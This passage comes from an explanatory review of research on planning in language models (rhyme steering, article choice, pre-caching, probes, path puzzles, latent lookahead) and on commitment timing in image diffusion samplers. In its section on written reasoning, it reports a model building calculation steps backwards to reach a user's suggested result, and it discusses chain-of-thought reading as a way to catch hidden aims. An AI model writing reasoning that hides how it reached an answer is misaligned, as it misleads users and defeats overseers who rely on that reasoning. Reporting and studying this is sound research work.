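The test has two weaknesses. The first is that opening lines ending in "night" are often about darkness, so a second line that continues the subject may favour "light" regardless of rhyme. Steering partly controls for this because it changes the rhyme while keeping the first line the same, but a vector averaged over lines about darkness may carry some of their subject as well as their sound. The second weakness is that a line ending in "in the night" could pass because of "in the", even if the rhyme had no influence on the model's output until two words before the end.

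Maar and colleagues' study of Gemma2 9B suggests that much of the preparation happens late. They found two attention heads that take information from the last word of the first line and from the line break. Copying only the steered output of these heads into a normal run reproduced between 59 and 93 percent of the steering effect in four couplets. In one couplet, the choice after "enduring" shifted from "every trick" towards "sun and rain". The heads attended to the first line throughout the second but affected the next word only at certain points, usually near the end.

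Hanna and Ameisen's feature circuits show a similar process in the larger Qwen-3 models. The model writes the first part of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that signal an approaching line ending direct attention back to the first line, which brings in features for its rhyme sound. When the researchers boosted the line-ending features early in the line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two words too early, so these features help determine when the rhyme comes.

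To test whether the larger models prepare at all, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines on 43 topics, written by Qwen-3 32B. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a first line, multiplying their activations by −3, and added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, a moderate rate given that the 14B model rhymed correctly in only about 60 percent of couplets without steering. The other words also changed by more than random sampling would explain.

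The researchers then compared these new words with the ones the model had originally written. They removed the last word from both versions of the line and had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often for both versions, so the steering had changed the earlier words without making them more likely to lead to the rhyme.

The two tests differ in how strongly other cues push the model towards the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which gave the model a strong reason to choose the new rhyme whatever words came before it, so a small contribution from those words would be hard to see. Maar and colleagues removed every other cue, so their test can detect slight preparation. Their sample included Qwen3 models, which also beat chance. Both results could therefore be right if the words before the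 rhyme favour it a little in Qwen3, but not enough to matter when other cues already strongly suggest it. Hanna and Ameisen also report that their method for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so their steering may have changed only part of what the model represents.

The evidence points clearly to improvisation in Gemma-2-2B, at least on the couplet used with Claude. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested the instruction-tuned version with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features that encoded a later word affected both that word and the words before it. The features that favoured "habit" mattered only at the last step, where one set responded to the sounds in "grab it" and another to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Anthropic's researchers had expected to find nearly this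 mechanism in Claude.

### Planning one or two words ahead

Hanna and Ameisen found their clearest evidence of planning over a much shorter distance. They gave models short descriptions like the one of an accountant, and recorded whether each model chose "a" or "an" before the noun. Of the 458 descriptions, 353 called for "a", so a model could score 77 percent by always choosing "a", which is what the 0.6B and 1.7B models did. The 4B and 8B models correctly chose "an" some of the time, and only the models of 14B and above did so in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it.

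A related task shows that the smaller models failed to plan even when they could work out the answer. Given a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model has to write "is" before it writes "1". Small models got the number right but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so they had not used the number to choose the verb.

To find out how the successful models do it, the researchers identified features for the expected noun that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where a model had failed, even in the 4B and 8B models. Changing random features did not help. The noun features could have favoured "an" directly, through some overlap between "accountant" and "an" in the model's output scores. To test this, the researchers froze all the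 other features, leaving only the direct route, and the effect became much weaker. The noun features therefore seem to work largely through other features, such as those that promote the article itself.

Neither manipulation had much effect on sentences that called for "a". The models appear to use "a" by default and to need the noun only when it requires a less common word. The default is usually correct, so a model gains little by working out the noun early. This could explain why even a capable model shows no sign of planning on many prompts.

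Maar and colleagues report a similar effect in all 23 of their models, using pairs of answers such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the end of the question changed the noun and shifted the article to match. This is consistent with the failures of the smallest Qwen-3 models, because steering can change how often a model writes "an" even if the model still gets many articles wrong. Maar and colleagues also selected questions that were easy for small models and put two worked examples before each one, with "a bicycle" and "an airplane" as the answers. The best place to steer was usually the last word of the question, so steering may work partly by changing how the model interprets the question.

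The researchers tried to separate these possibilities by asking Gemma3 27B a harder question: "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93 percent of answers and "1" in 58 percent. When they typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never went on to write "1", so the steering had changed the planned number as well as the verb. Across all the test questions, though, steering changed the number at most 9 percent of the time, so this prompt was unusually responsive.

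Models also plan a few words ahead in ordinary prose, but rarely. While studying couplets, Hanna and Ameisen noticed that Qwen-3 14B sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". They then boosted such features while models continued fragments of simple children's stories. In one story, a girl who "saw a cat and started to follow it" instead "saw a cat in the night". With the feature for "dream" boosted, models sometimes wrote "a recurring dream". The word "recurring" fits only because "dream" follows, so this is backward planning on a small scale. Even in the 14B model, however, at most 10 percent of outputs contained the target word, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to fit it.

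Planning should matter more in code than in stories, because a program with the wrong ending fails. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examined 60 basic Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve. One task was to sort pairs such as ("English", 88) by their second element. The correct code is "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])", where 1 refers to the second element because Python counts from 0. Before the model wrote the comma after "marks", it already had features that favoured "1". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket after "marks" instead, and the program sorted the pairs by subject name.

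The method classified 13 of the 60 tasks as planned and 11 as improvised, and left 36 undecided. The base version of the model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, though the planned tasks may simply have been harder. The base model also sometimes planned towards the wrong token. On a task about tetrahedral numbers, it produced an incorrect formula, but it produced the correct one when the researchers suppressed features for a minus sign.

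The criteria behind this classification are easier to meet than they sound. They require the planned token to disappear and the words leading up to it to change. In the sorting example, changing the next token is enough to meet both, because the model has nowhere to put a "1" once the bracket closes. The experiment shows that a feature associated with "1" helped to produce the comma, but it can't show that the model had worked out that it needed the second element. A feature can also respond to several unrelated things. The researchers found some features that met both criteria even though only one of the ten words most strongly associated with each had any connection with the task.

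### Does looking back count as planning?

A poet who can see the first line while writing the second doesn't need to memorise the rhyme, only to take account of it when choosing the other words. A language model is in much the same position, because attention gives it access to the activations of every earlier token each time it produces a new one. If it attends to "fright" from the first word of the second line onwards and chooses words that lead to "night", it has planned the line just as much as a model that first copied the rhyme to the line break. On this view, Ma and Rui's result for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B shows how these models move the information, but not whether they plan.

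The opposing argument is that the last word of the first line represents something already written. It limits the possible endings but doesn't choose one, and any model that rhymes has to use it. Hanna and Ameisen's counting program, which stores only the current number, is a close parallel. If reading the previous line were enough to count as planning, every competent rhyming program would be a planner, even one that didn't use the rhyme until the last word.

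The words in between distinguish these cases. A model that looks back only for the final word will write the same words leading up to it whatever the rhyme, while one that looks back earlier can adapt the line. Neither the location of the rhyme nor an experiment that measures only the last word can distinguish the two. The table shows how the answer for couplets depends on the test.

| What counts as planning | Applied by | Result in couplets |
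|---|---|---|
| An activation in the first line controls the rhyme of the second | Maar and colleagues, steering | All 23 models |
| The line break controls the rhyme | Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B only, of 14 models |
| Suppressing features for a later word removes that word and changes the words before it | *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Not found in Gemma-2-2B |
| Without the first line, the other words still favour the rhyme | Maar and colleagues, regeneration | All 23 models, above chance |
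| The steered words suit the new rhyme better than the original words did | Hanna and Ameisen | No clear improvement in Qwen-3 up to 14B |

The claim that planning is universal holds in a modest form. All 23 models wrote lines whose other words made the right rhyme somewhat more likely, but the test doesn't show how early in the line this began. Evidence from Gemma2 9B and Qwen-3 suggests that it often began near the end. So for most open models, it would be reasonable to say that "in the" served to reach "night", but much harder to defend the same claim about the first word of the line.

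Open models also seem to plan the end of a line less specifically than Claude does. Anthropic's researchers could steer Haiku to a chosen word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make Gemma2 9B end a line in "light" instead of "night", or the reverse, steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points, and in Gemma3 27B by at most 50. Steering from one rhyme family to another worked better, so these models appear to settle on the sound first and leave much of the choice of word until later.

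### What changes with size

Larger models rhyme better, and most measures of planning rise with rhyming ability. Maar and colleagues found the same advantage for instruction-tuned models over base models, which suggests that size is only one of the causes. Within Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen saw forward planning improve before backward planning. The 4B and 8B models were at a middle stage, with features for the planned noun that were often inactive when the model chose the wrong article. In the story experiment, larger Qwen-3 models were also more likely to adapt a phrase to a planned word.

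A model's size doesn't predict whether it uses information at the line break to rhyme. Gemma2 9B does, but the larger Gemma-3-12B does not, and neither does Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. Something in the design or training of particular models must matter, but Ma and Rui don't settle what. Probe results rise with size in all three model families, but the extra information the probes detect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B is not information those models use to rhyme.

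Hanna and Ameisen suggest that preparation might come late because a network has to learn a separate way to work back from each kind of goal. Choosing "an" for "accountant", for example, takes different machinery from building a line towards "night". The network may learn these methods only after it has used up simpler ways to improve its predictions. Standard training also puts little pressure on it to prepare. During pretraining, a model predicts each next token of a text that people have already written. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the program still supplies the correct "an" before the next prediction, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for complete outputs of its own, so the model does have to continue from its mistakes, which might encourage more planning.

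These papers don't test this explanation, and the evidence for the trend comes from small models. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits only in models up to 14B because the tools they needed for larger open models were scarce. Jacopin proposes looking for the smallest open model that reproduces the whole Claude result, including features for the planned word at the line break. Gemma-3-27B is the obvious candidate among the models tested so far because it already uses the line break, but the single-word steering results suggest that it stores something closer to a rhyme sound there than a chosen word.

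## How far ahead text models look beyond a single line

A rhyme gives a model a target only a few words away, but a paragraph or a whole answer has no such target. In 2023, a common view was that models wrote these longer texts without any overall plan. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft took this view of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They based it on failures, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) list in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* as arithmetic, summarization, and writing poems and stories.

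Arithmetic shows the difficulty most clearly. The product of 1,405 and 1,421 is 1,996,505, which starts with 1 rather than 2 only because it falls 3,495 short of two million. A model that writes the product from left to right without any working therefore has to compute nearly all of it before writing the first digit. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) reported that GPT-4 could not reliably add or multiply, and called it naive to expect such models to plan with any success. *Loquacity and Visible Emotion* (2023) suggested that some of ChatGPT's most glaring limitations came from an architecture that forces it to be "forward-only".

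Failures like these show that GPT-4 often did not look far enough ahead, but they don't rule out that it sometimes did, since a model might plan an essay and still multiply badly. Later researchers looked for plans in models' activations instead.

### Storing information for later words

Information about later words can build up in a network without any planning. To predict the next token, a model computes a lot about the text so far, and attention lets every later position read the results. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons those results might help later. In pre-caching, the model computes something that does not help with the present token but will help with a later one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the present token also happen to help most with later ones, so later predictions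 benefit incidentally.

Training can produce pre-caching because it adjusts the network to reduce the error at every position. An error at the fiftieth token depends partly on activations at the tenth, so the adjustment also changes what the network computes at the tenth. Wu and colleagues removed this effect with "myopic" training, in which an error at one position changes only the computation at that position. A myopic model can still use earlier activations, but its training doesn't reward preparing them for later positions. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model, pre-caching was not contributing much to the ordinary model's predictions.

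One experiment tested whether a network pre-caches, meaning it computes and stores information for later positions, when the task requires it. At each position, a small two-layer model received a random number x. Usually it only had to repeat x, but with probability p it had to add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers. A network this small can't compute ten sines at once, so it does well only if it computes each sine when the number arrives. With p at 0.01, about 90 percent of the sines are never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The ordinary model stored them anyway, and its error was 0.096. The myopic model, which was trained without any incentive to help later positions, had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

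On ordinary text, the difference nearly disappeared. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 64-token passages and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic, but reads the past activations of the ordinary model | 3.26 |

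Access to earlier text improved the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94 percent of that improvement without preparing for later tokens. The model in the last row could use each position entirely for the next token, and it gained only 0.02, so the ordinary model was giving up very little on the next token to help with later ones.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the disadvantage of myopic training grew until it was no longer negligible in the largest. A model with 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about how much recent models prepare. Passages of 64 tokens are also too short to show whether a model prepares for a later paragraph.

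Altering a breadcrumb may change the later text, as altering the stored number does in the counting program, even though the model did not compute the breadcrumb for that text. A change in the later text is therefore not enough to show that the model computed something for later use.

### Predicting a reply from its prompt

A plan for a whole reply would presumably include some of its general properties, such as its length or its conclusion. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict such properties before the reply began. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with their base versions. They saved the activations from which each model would produce its first token, let it write the reply, and trained small neural networks to predict six things about it:

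- how many tokens it would contain
- how many steps a maths solution would take
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its choice
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The probes predicted all six better than chance. A probe trained on one collection of maths problems or stories also worked on another, though less accurately. Within each family of models, the probes worked better on larger models. The probes also estimated reply length much better than the models did. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to predict the length of their own answers, the base models' predictions had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better.

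Hanna and Ameisen object that a successful probe is at most evidence of a goal, whereas planning also requires working out how to reach it. In response to this study, they ran a patching experiment on the animals in models' stories, and the patch changed the animal at all in fewer than 30 percent of cases. It had more effect on Llama-3 8B, the only model both teams tested, than on the others, so the end of that model's prompt may have some influence on which animal it chooses.

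One of the six properties, whether an answer will be wrong, gives a further reason to doubt that the probes detect planning. In one published example, a model answered that damage to the median nerve, which runs down the arm to the hand, causes "winging of scapula", a shoulder problem that comes from a different nerve. A probe can predict above chance that an answer like this will be wrong, even though the model did not plan the error. The probe more likely detects that the question is hard or that the model's knowledge is limited. Predictions of length could work the same way. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a long answer whoever writes it, so a probe that detected the type of question would predict the length fairly well. Dong and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing. Comparing them with a predictor that is given only the text, as Jung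 and colleagues did, would be a harder test.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at later points in the reply. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that models begin with an outline, attend to local wording in the middle, and return to the reply as a whole at the end. Another explanation is that the probes, which were trained on activations at the end of the prompt, could not detect the same information mid-reply because it might be represented differently there. The rise at the end would be expected in either case, because by then the text itself points to the outcome.

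Dong and colleagues leave open whether the activations they read affect the reply. Even if the activations have no effect, a company could use them to estimate a reply's length and allocate computing power, or to flag a probable mistake before the model makes it. But editing them to change the reply works only if they affect it, and there is only weak evidence that they affect which animal appears in a story.

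### Why the horizon depends on the task

Predicting the general character of a reply is much easier than predicting its words. Ma and Rui tested word prediction on ordinary text as a control for their rhyme experiments. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and trained linear probes to predict the token a given distance ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it was no better than always guessing the most common words, at any layer of the three models.

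In their couplets, the rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the line break, but the probes predicted it far better. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine how much information the activations contain about a later word. The eighth word of an ordinary continuation depends on several choices the model hasn't made yet, and settling it early would do little to help the model. The weaker prediction in ordinary text doesn't contradict Dong and colleagues, since a model could represent that a story will be about a fox without representing which word comes eighth.

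In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared how far ahead models look on different tasks, using a method that doesn't rely on predicting particular words. They trained small language models, then used a separate network to compress large blocks of activations into short codes. One code summarised everything the model had computed over the prompt, and others summarised its state just before each later token. They then calculated the mutual information between the prompt code and each later code, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

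For sentences from an artificial grammar with local rules much like those of real syntax, the mutual information dropped to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. But when the model had to find a route through a network of numbered points, the prompt code remained informative about later points, and on short routes it contained more information about the second missing point than the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the destination, as a person might.

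They also looked at puzzles with two correct routes and one decoy. After a model had written one correct route, its prompt activations were still more similar to the other correct route than to the decoy. The ratio was 7.6 for short routes and 1.45 for long ones. This resembles the accountant example, in which a network assigns weight to several nouns without selecting one.

Mutual information measures association, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct measure of planning. They also divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the results can show how quickly information declines within a task but not which task has more of it. Still, the pattern of decline differs enough between tasks that it is reasonable to conclude that a network looks further ahead when the next token depends on what comes later. In most sentences, that dependence is weak.

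### How next-token training can fail to teach foresight

If a task requires foresight, one might expect training to supply it eventually. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle in which it usually does not. Several separate paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the centre is 7 and the paths are 7–4–9–2, 7–1–5–8 and 7–3–6–0. The prompt lists the links in random order, always with the point nearer the centre first:

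5 8, 7 3, 4 9, 7 1, 6 0, 9 2, 7 4, 1 5, 3 6

It then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is 7 1 5 8.

The puzzle is simple to solve backwards. Only one link ends in 8, and it begins with 5. Only one ends in 5, and it begins with 1. Only one ends in 1, and it begins with 7. But the model has to write the answer forwards, so it needs to finish this whole search before it writes the 1.

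Standard training lets the model predict later tokens of the answer without that search. It uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. To predict 5, the model sees 7 1 and only has to find the link that begins with 1. To predict 8, it looks for the link that begins with 5. Neither step requires knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

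The only token that requires foresight is the 1, because three links begin with 7. Once the model has learned to look up the other tokens, only its error on the 1 can teach it to search backward, and that error does not fall with partial progress. A network that has learned two of the three backward steps still picks the wrong path most of the time. If a network had to find the right operation among ten candidates at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 possible combinations would reduce the error.

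The experiments supported this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two kinds of network, including a pretrained GPT-2 model, on 200,000 puzzles. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same size they did about as well as random guessing, which is right one time in five when there are five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path correctly to its end, even when it was the wrong one.

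Two changes to training helped. When the researchers reversed the answer, so that the model wrote 8 5 1 7, even small models trained from scratch learned the task, because every step was now a lookup. The other change replaced the earlier answer tokens with blanks, so the model had to predict the whole answer without relying on them. This was usually too hard for the models to learn at all, but it worked on some easier puzzles, where they learned the points nearest the goal first.

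Failing to learn how to choose the first step is different from the more familiar problem of small mistakes accumulating. A model with a 1 percent chance of error at each token has only a 13 percent chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). But that model may know the right plan, and a program that checks its work and backtracks could correct its mistakes. Checking each step helps less if the model never learned to choose the first one. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that the two problems can combine, because when generating text the model has to continue from its own wrong first step.

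Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction suffers in a similar way. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. In training, a model can learn to deduce the resolution from the earlier parts, but may never learn that an author has to work out the backstory before writing the conflict. They expect such a model to invent conflicts at random and then force a resolution. They acknowledge that this would be hard to test, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also calls the extension from this puzzle to more complex planning a conjecture.

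Next-token training doesn't always fail on route-finding. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' models found 92 percent of short routes and 60 percent of long ones with it, although their puzzles had two correct answers and always used the same start and goal labels. When they also trained the models to predict several tokens at once, success on long routes rose to 85 percent, while success on short ones did not improve. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models trained to look both forwards and backwards along the sequence reliably solved Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle. Failures on that puzzle therefore reflect a weakness in next-token training, not a limit on what language models can learn to anticipate.

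### Drafting the answer in activations

Bachmann later worked at Apple on a remedy called latent lookahead, which makes the model predict several tokens ahead before it chooses the next one. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Normally a model turns its final activation into a token, which becomes the next input. In latent lookahead, the model feeds the activation itself back in and repeats this a set number of times before writing the next token. During training, the first of these hidden steps has to predict the next token, the second the token after that, and so on. The hidden steps can also use information from one another, so the prediction of a later token can change the prediction of an earlier one.

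Noci and colleagues explain the benefit of looking ahead with a small Sudoku. The first blank could be 1 or 3 based on its row and column. A later blank can only be 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills the first blank immediately has to guess unless it has already worked out the later one.

The main experiments used a two-layer network trained from scratch, with enough hidden steps to cover the whole solution or chain of reasoning. The comparison models either used standard training or had the same number of "pause" tokens, which give a model extra computation but don't train it to look ahead.

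| Task | Standard training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which of two points a start connects to | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The improvement on full-size Sudoku is the most informative, because extra computation alone did not help there. The maze result is much weaker. Latent lookahead solved 43 of the 200 test mazes and standard training solved 37, a difference that could easily be chance. Making the network deeper did not match latent lookahead on the small Sudoku, where a standard model with 32 layers solved 80 percent.

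Noci and colleagues also converted each hidden step into probabilities for the four symbols of the small Sudoku. Some steps gave nearly all the probability to one symbol, while others divided it between several. As the model took more steps, its prediction for the first blank moved towards the correct symbol. A model of this kind has a draft of its answer before it writes the first token, though parts of the draft may still be undecided.

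So far this method works only for small models trained with it from the start. When the researchers added it to two existing language models, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, results on maths and logic problems were mixed and overall no better than with ordinary training. These models seemed to have difficulty learning to look ahead.

### Reasoning written out before the answer

Most current systems handle hard problems by writing out their reasoning first, which requires no change to the network. In the path puzzle, a model that can make notes could write 8, 5, 1, 7 and then copy the list in reverse. Each note takes one lookup, and the difficult first step of the answer is already written down when the model needs it. The list is an explicit plan in Maar and colleagues' sense. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe the reversed path as a chain of thought that their puzzle requires but never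 provides. They also cite theoretical work arguing that next-token prediction can learn some otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks when the training examples spell out each step.

Written reasoning looks like a plan whether or not the answer depends on it, so researchers have to test whether the model had already reached the answer. In one of their six tests, Dong and colleagues asked models to explain themselves in one short sentence and then choose among five options. A probe applied before the explanation predicted the eventual choice better than chance. The questions tested common sense and social understanding. One asked where Sammy should go to be where the people are, and the model explained that Sammy would go to a populated area before choosing "populated areas". On a question like this, a model may well have the answer from the start, and the explanation adds little.

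However, predicting a choice better than chance does not show that the choice was already settled. Dong and colleagues always had the model pick its most probable token, and under random sampling it might write a different explanation and choose a different option. Sampling many continuations from successive points in the reasoning would locate where the choice becomes settled.

The clearest case of an answer coming first is in Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asked for a calculation that was too hard for the model and suggested a result, the model planned backwards, as in the couplet, and chose an intermediate figure that would lead to the suggested result. Its steps were meant to reach the user's number rather than find the right one, and a reader of the text would not have known. Hanna and Ameisen note that the open models they studied, which had up to 14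 billion parameters, struggle with planning tasks this complex.

If a model solves a problem far more often after writing out the steps, those steps must contribute to the additional correct answers, which were not available to the model at the start. The small Sudoku and path-finding models show how large the difference between working with and without written steps can be, because standard training left them unable to look far enough ahead on their own.

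Text that a model has already written can also lead it to a wrong answer. Hanna and Ameisen reran their subtraction problems about animals with the wrong verb typed in, such as "there is" when several animals were left. The smaller models still gave the right number. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were much less accurate, and after "is" they tended to write "1". These larger models could do the subtraction, but they made the number agree with the verb. In longer reasoning, an early mistake might similarly keep a model from a conclusion it could otherwise have reached.

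The same dependence makes written reasoning useful for oversight. Hanna and Ameisen point out that, in experiments, researchers have caught models pursuing hidden aims by reading their chains of thought. This works only if the model writes down what determines its answer, and Haiku's calculation shows that it may not. An observer can test a particular case by changing a step in the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the conclusion changes to match, the model was using that step. If it stays the same, the model may have reached its answer in another way, or it may have noticed the altered step and corrected it.

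## When an image diffusion model settles what it will draw

A language model never revises a token it has written, so its output becomes final piece by piece. An image diffusion model can change every pixel at every step, and no part of the picture is finished until near the end. A half-made picture of a horse might therefore still become a truck. How late such a change can happen depends partly on the sampler, the rule that turns the network's estimates into a finished picture.

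### Deterministic and random samplers

Suppose that a noisy state x is a clean picture plus random noise of size s, which starts large and falls towards zero during generation. At each step, the network takes x and s and returns D, its estimate of the clean picture. To get from noise size s to a smaller size s′, a deterministic sampler keeps the estimate and shrinks everything else in proportion:

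x′ = D + (s′/s)(x − D)

The formula contains no random draw, so the same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture every time. A random sampler moves about twice as far towards D, then adds just enough fresh noise to bring the total back up to s′.

Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, explains that with a perfect network, deterministic and random samplers both produce pictures from the same distribution as the training data, but they get from one noise level to the next differently. With a deterministic sampler, the initial noise determines every aspect of the picture, while with a random sampler the outcome stays open until the noise still to come is too weak to change it.

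### A picture with one pixel

The single pixel used earlier to explain denoising, white (+1) or black (−1) with equal odds, also shows the difference between the samplers. After the addition of noise of size s, a white pixel produces the value x with a probability proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2s²), and a black one with a probability proportional to exp(−(x + 1)²/2s²). Dividing the first by the second gives exp(2x/s²), so the chance that x came from a white pixel is

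p(white | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/s²))

With a perfect network and a random sampler, p is also the chance that generation continuing from x will end in white, because such a sampler reverses the noising process. The ideal estimate is again the weighted average of the two colours, 2p − 1.

| Noise size s | Noisy value x | Ideal estimate D | Chance of white, random sampler | Chance of white, deterministic sampler |
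|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.9997 | 1 |

The last column follows from the deterministic sampler's formula. When x is positive, D is positive too, and x′ is a weighted average of the two, so x stays positive and every positive starting value ends in white. The random sampler can cross zero. In one large step from s = 3 to s = 2, the deterministic sampler moves x from 3 to 2.1. The random sampler moves it to 1.2 and adds noise of size 1.7, so x ends up below zero about one time in four.

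In the first row, the network receives the same x and s under both samplers, so it computes the same activations and returns the same light grey, 0.32, whether the ending is certain or has a one in three chance of going the other way. The certainty comes from the rule the program applies afterwards, and nothing inside the network corresponds to it.

The random sampler also limits how well any probe of the activations can predict the ending. At x = 3 and s = 3, no probe could predict it correctly more than 66 percent of the time, because the ending depends partly on noise that the program has not yet drawn.

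### Commitment as a phase transition

Across many runs, the noisy values form a single hump around 0 while s is large. The values for white pixels centre on +1 and those for black pixels on −1, each with spread s. Two bell curves of equal size merge into one hump unless their centres are more than two spreads apart, so the hump splits in two once s falls below 1. Individual runs can still go either way at that point. At s = 1, a pixel with x = 1 has a 12 percent chance of ending black.

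Physicists call this kind of event a phase transition with symmetry breaking. A landscape with one valley develops two, and a ball that could have rested in the middle has to roll into one of them. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) calls the moments when a run settles into a class "speciation times" and relates them to pitchfork-shaped splits. In this theory, after a later "collapse time", a run heads for one particular training example.

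Real classes are never perfectly balanced, and the rarer outcome becomes distinct later in generation. If 80 percent of the pixels are white, Khilar's formulas give a single hump that drifts towards white, and a separate black hump appears only when s has fallen to about 0.67.

Larger pictures split earlier because many pixels carry evidence about the same choice. If n pixels must be all white or all black together, their average has the same two centres, but its noise is only s/√n, so the split comes at s = √n. An area of 1,024 pixels would split at s = 32, and a detail of 16 pixels at s = 4. Large features should therefore settle before small ones as s falls. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related effect in the trained image model EDM2, where coarse patterns become unstable at the critical points and structure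 then forms across long distances.

Most of the theory concerns simple distributions that researchers can solve exactly, so the timing in trained networks has to be measured. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, measured it using entropy, the uncertainty about the class that remains once the noisy state is known. For two equally likely classes, this entropy starts at one bit and falls to zero when the choice is settled.

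Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared the prompt "A wooden chair" with versions that added one detail. Uncertainty about blue walls or a black-and-white picture disappeared early, while uncertainty about a cat or a window lasted longer. In an EDM2 model that draws ImageNet classes, most classes settled in a similar middle range of noise, but the tiger shark settled earlier than most and the paintbrush much later.

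These entropies come from the model's own predictions, so errors in the predictions distort them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also poor at fine detail, and adding a cat to the prompt may change other parts of the picture too. The idea of a sharp transition also fits some models better than others. Handke and colleagues calculate that, as the number of dimensions grows, the transition sharpens under one common way of adding noise but stays spread out under the one that EDM models use. They don't yet know whether this matters in practice.

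### Restarting half-finished pictures

Khilar measured commitment more directly, by restarting a random sampler from unfinished pictures and counting the outcomes. The experiment used an Nvidia EDM model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Khilar generated 320 pictures, saved each at 12 noise levels, and restarted generation 12 times from every saved state, for a total of 46,080 restarts. A separate classifier, 98.4 percent accurate on real test pictures, identified the object in each result.

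A choice counted as settled at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts from that level, and from each lower level, matched the original picture on that choice. For the median picture, the choice between vehicle and animal was settled at a noise level of 2.4, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The exact class was settled at about half that level, 1.1.

The exact figures depend on how strict the rule is. For each pair of classes, such as cat and deer, Khilar also measured how often a picture that had ended as one class came out as the other when restarted. The table gives the median noise size below which this share stays under a threshold.

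| Threshold | Vehicle against animal | Two vehicles | Two animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 |

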